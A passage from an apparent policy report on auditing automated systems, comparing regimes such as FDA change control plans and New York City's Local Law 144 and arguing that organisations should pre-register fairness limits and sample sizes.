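| FDA change control plans | Safety and effectiveness of a medical device | At each planned change | The manufacturer, under a plan that the FDA has reviewed | In each plan |
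| New York City, Local Law 144 | Differences in selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity | Yearly | An independent auditor | A formula but no pass mark |
| Milan group's scheme (proposal) | Any stated property | Not specified | An accredited laboratory | In each certificate |
| R-BED (proposal) | Any stated claim | When evidence expires or the system changes | The organisation, with some independence if serious harm is possible | By the organisation, before the test |

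Of the binding texts in the table, only New York City's law prescribes how to calculate a fairness measure, and none sets a limit. A single limit for everyone would be hard to justify, because chance affects the measured gap much more in small groups than in large ones. Lawmakers could instead require each organisation to publish its limit and its minimum sample size before the check. The bank would then have had to announce its five-point limit in January and could not have raised it to 15 points in June.
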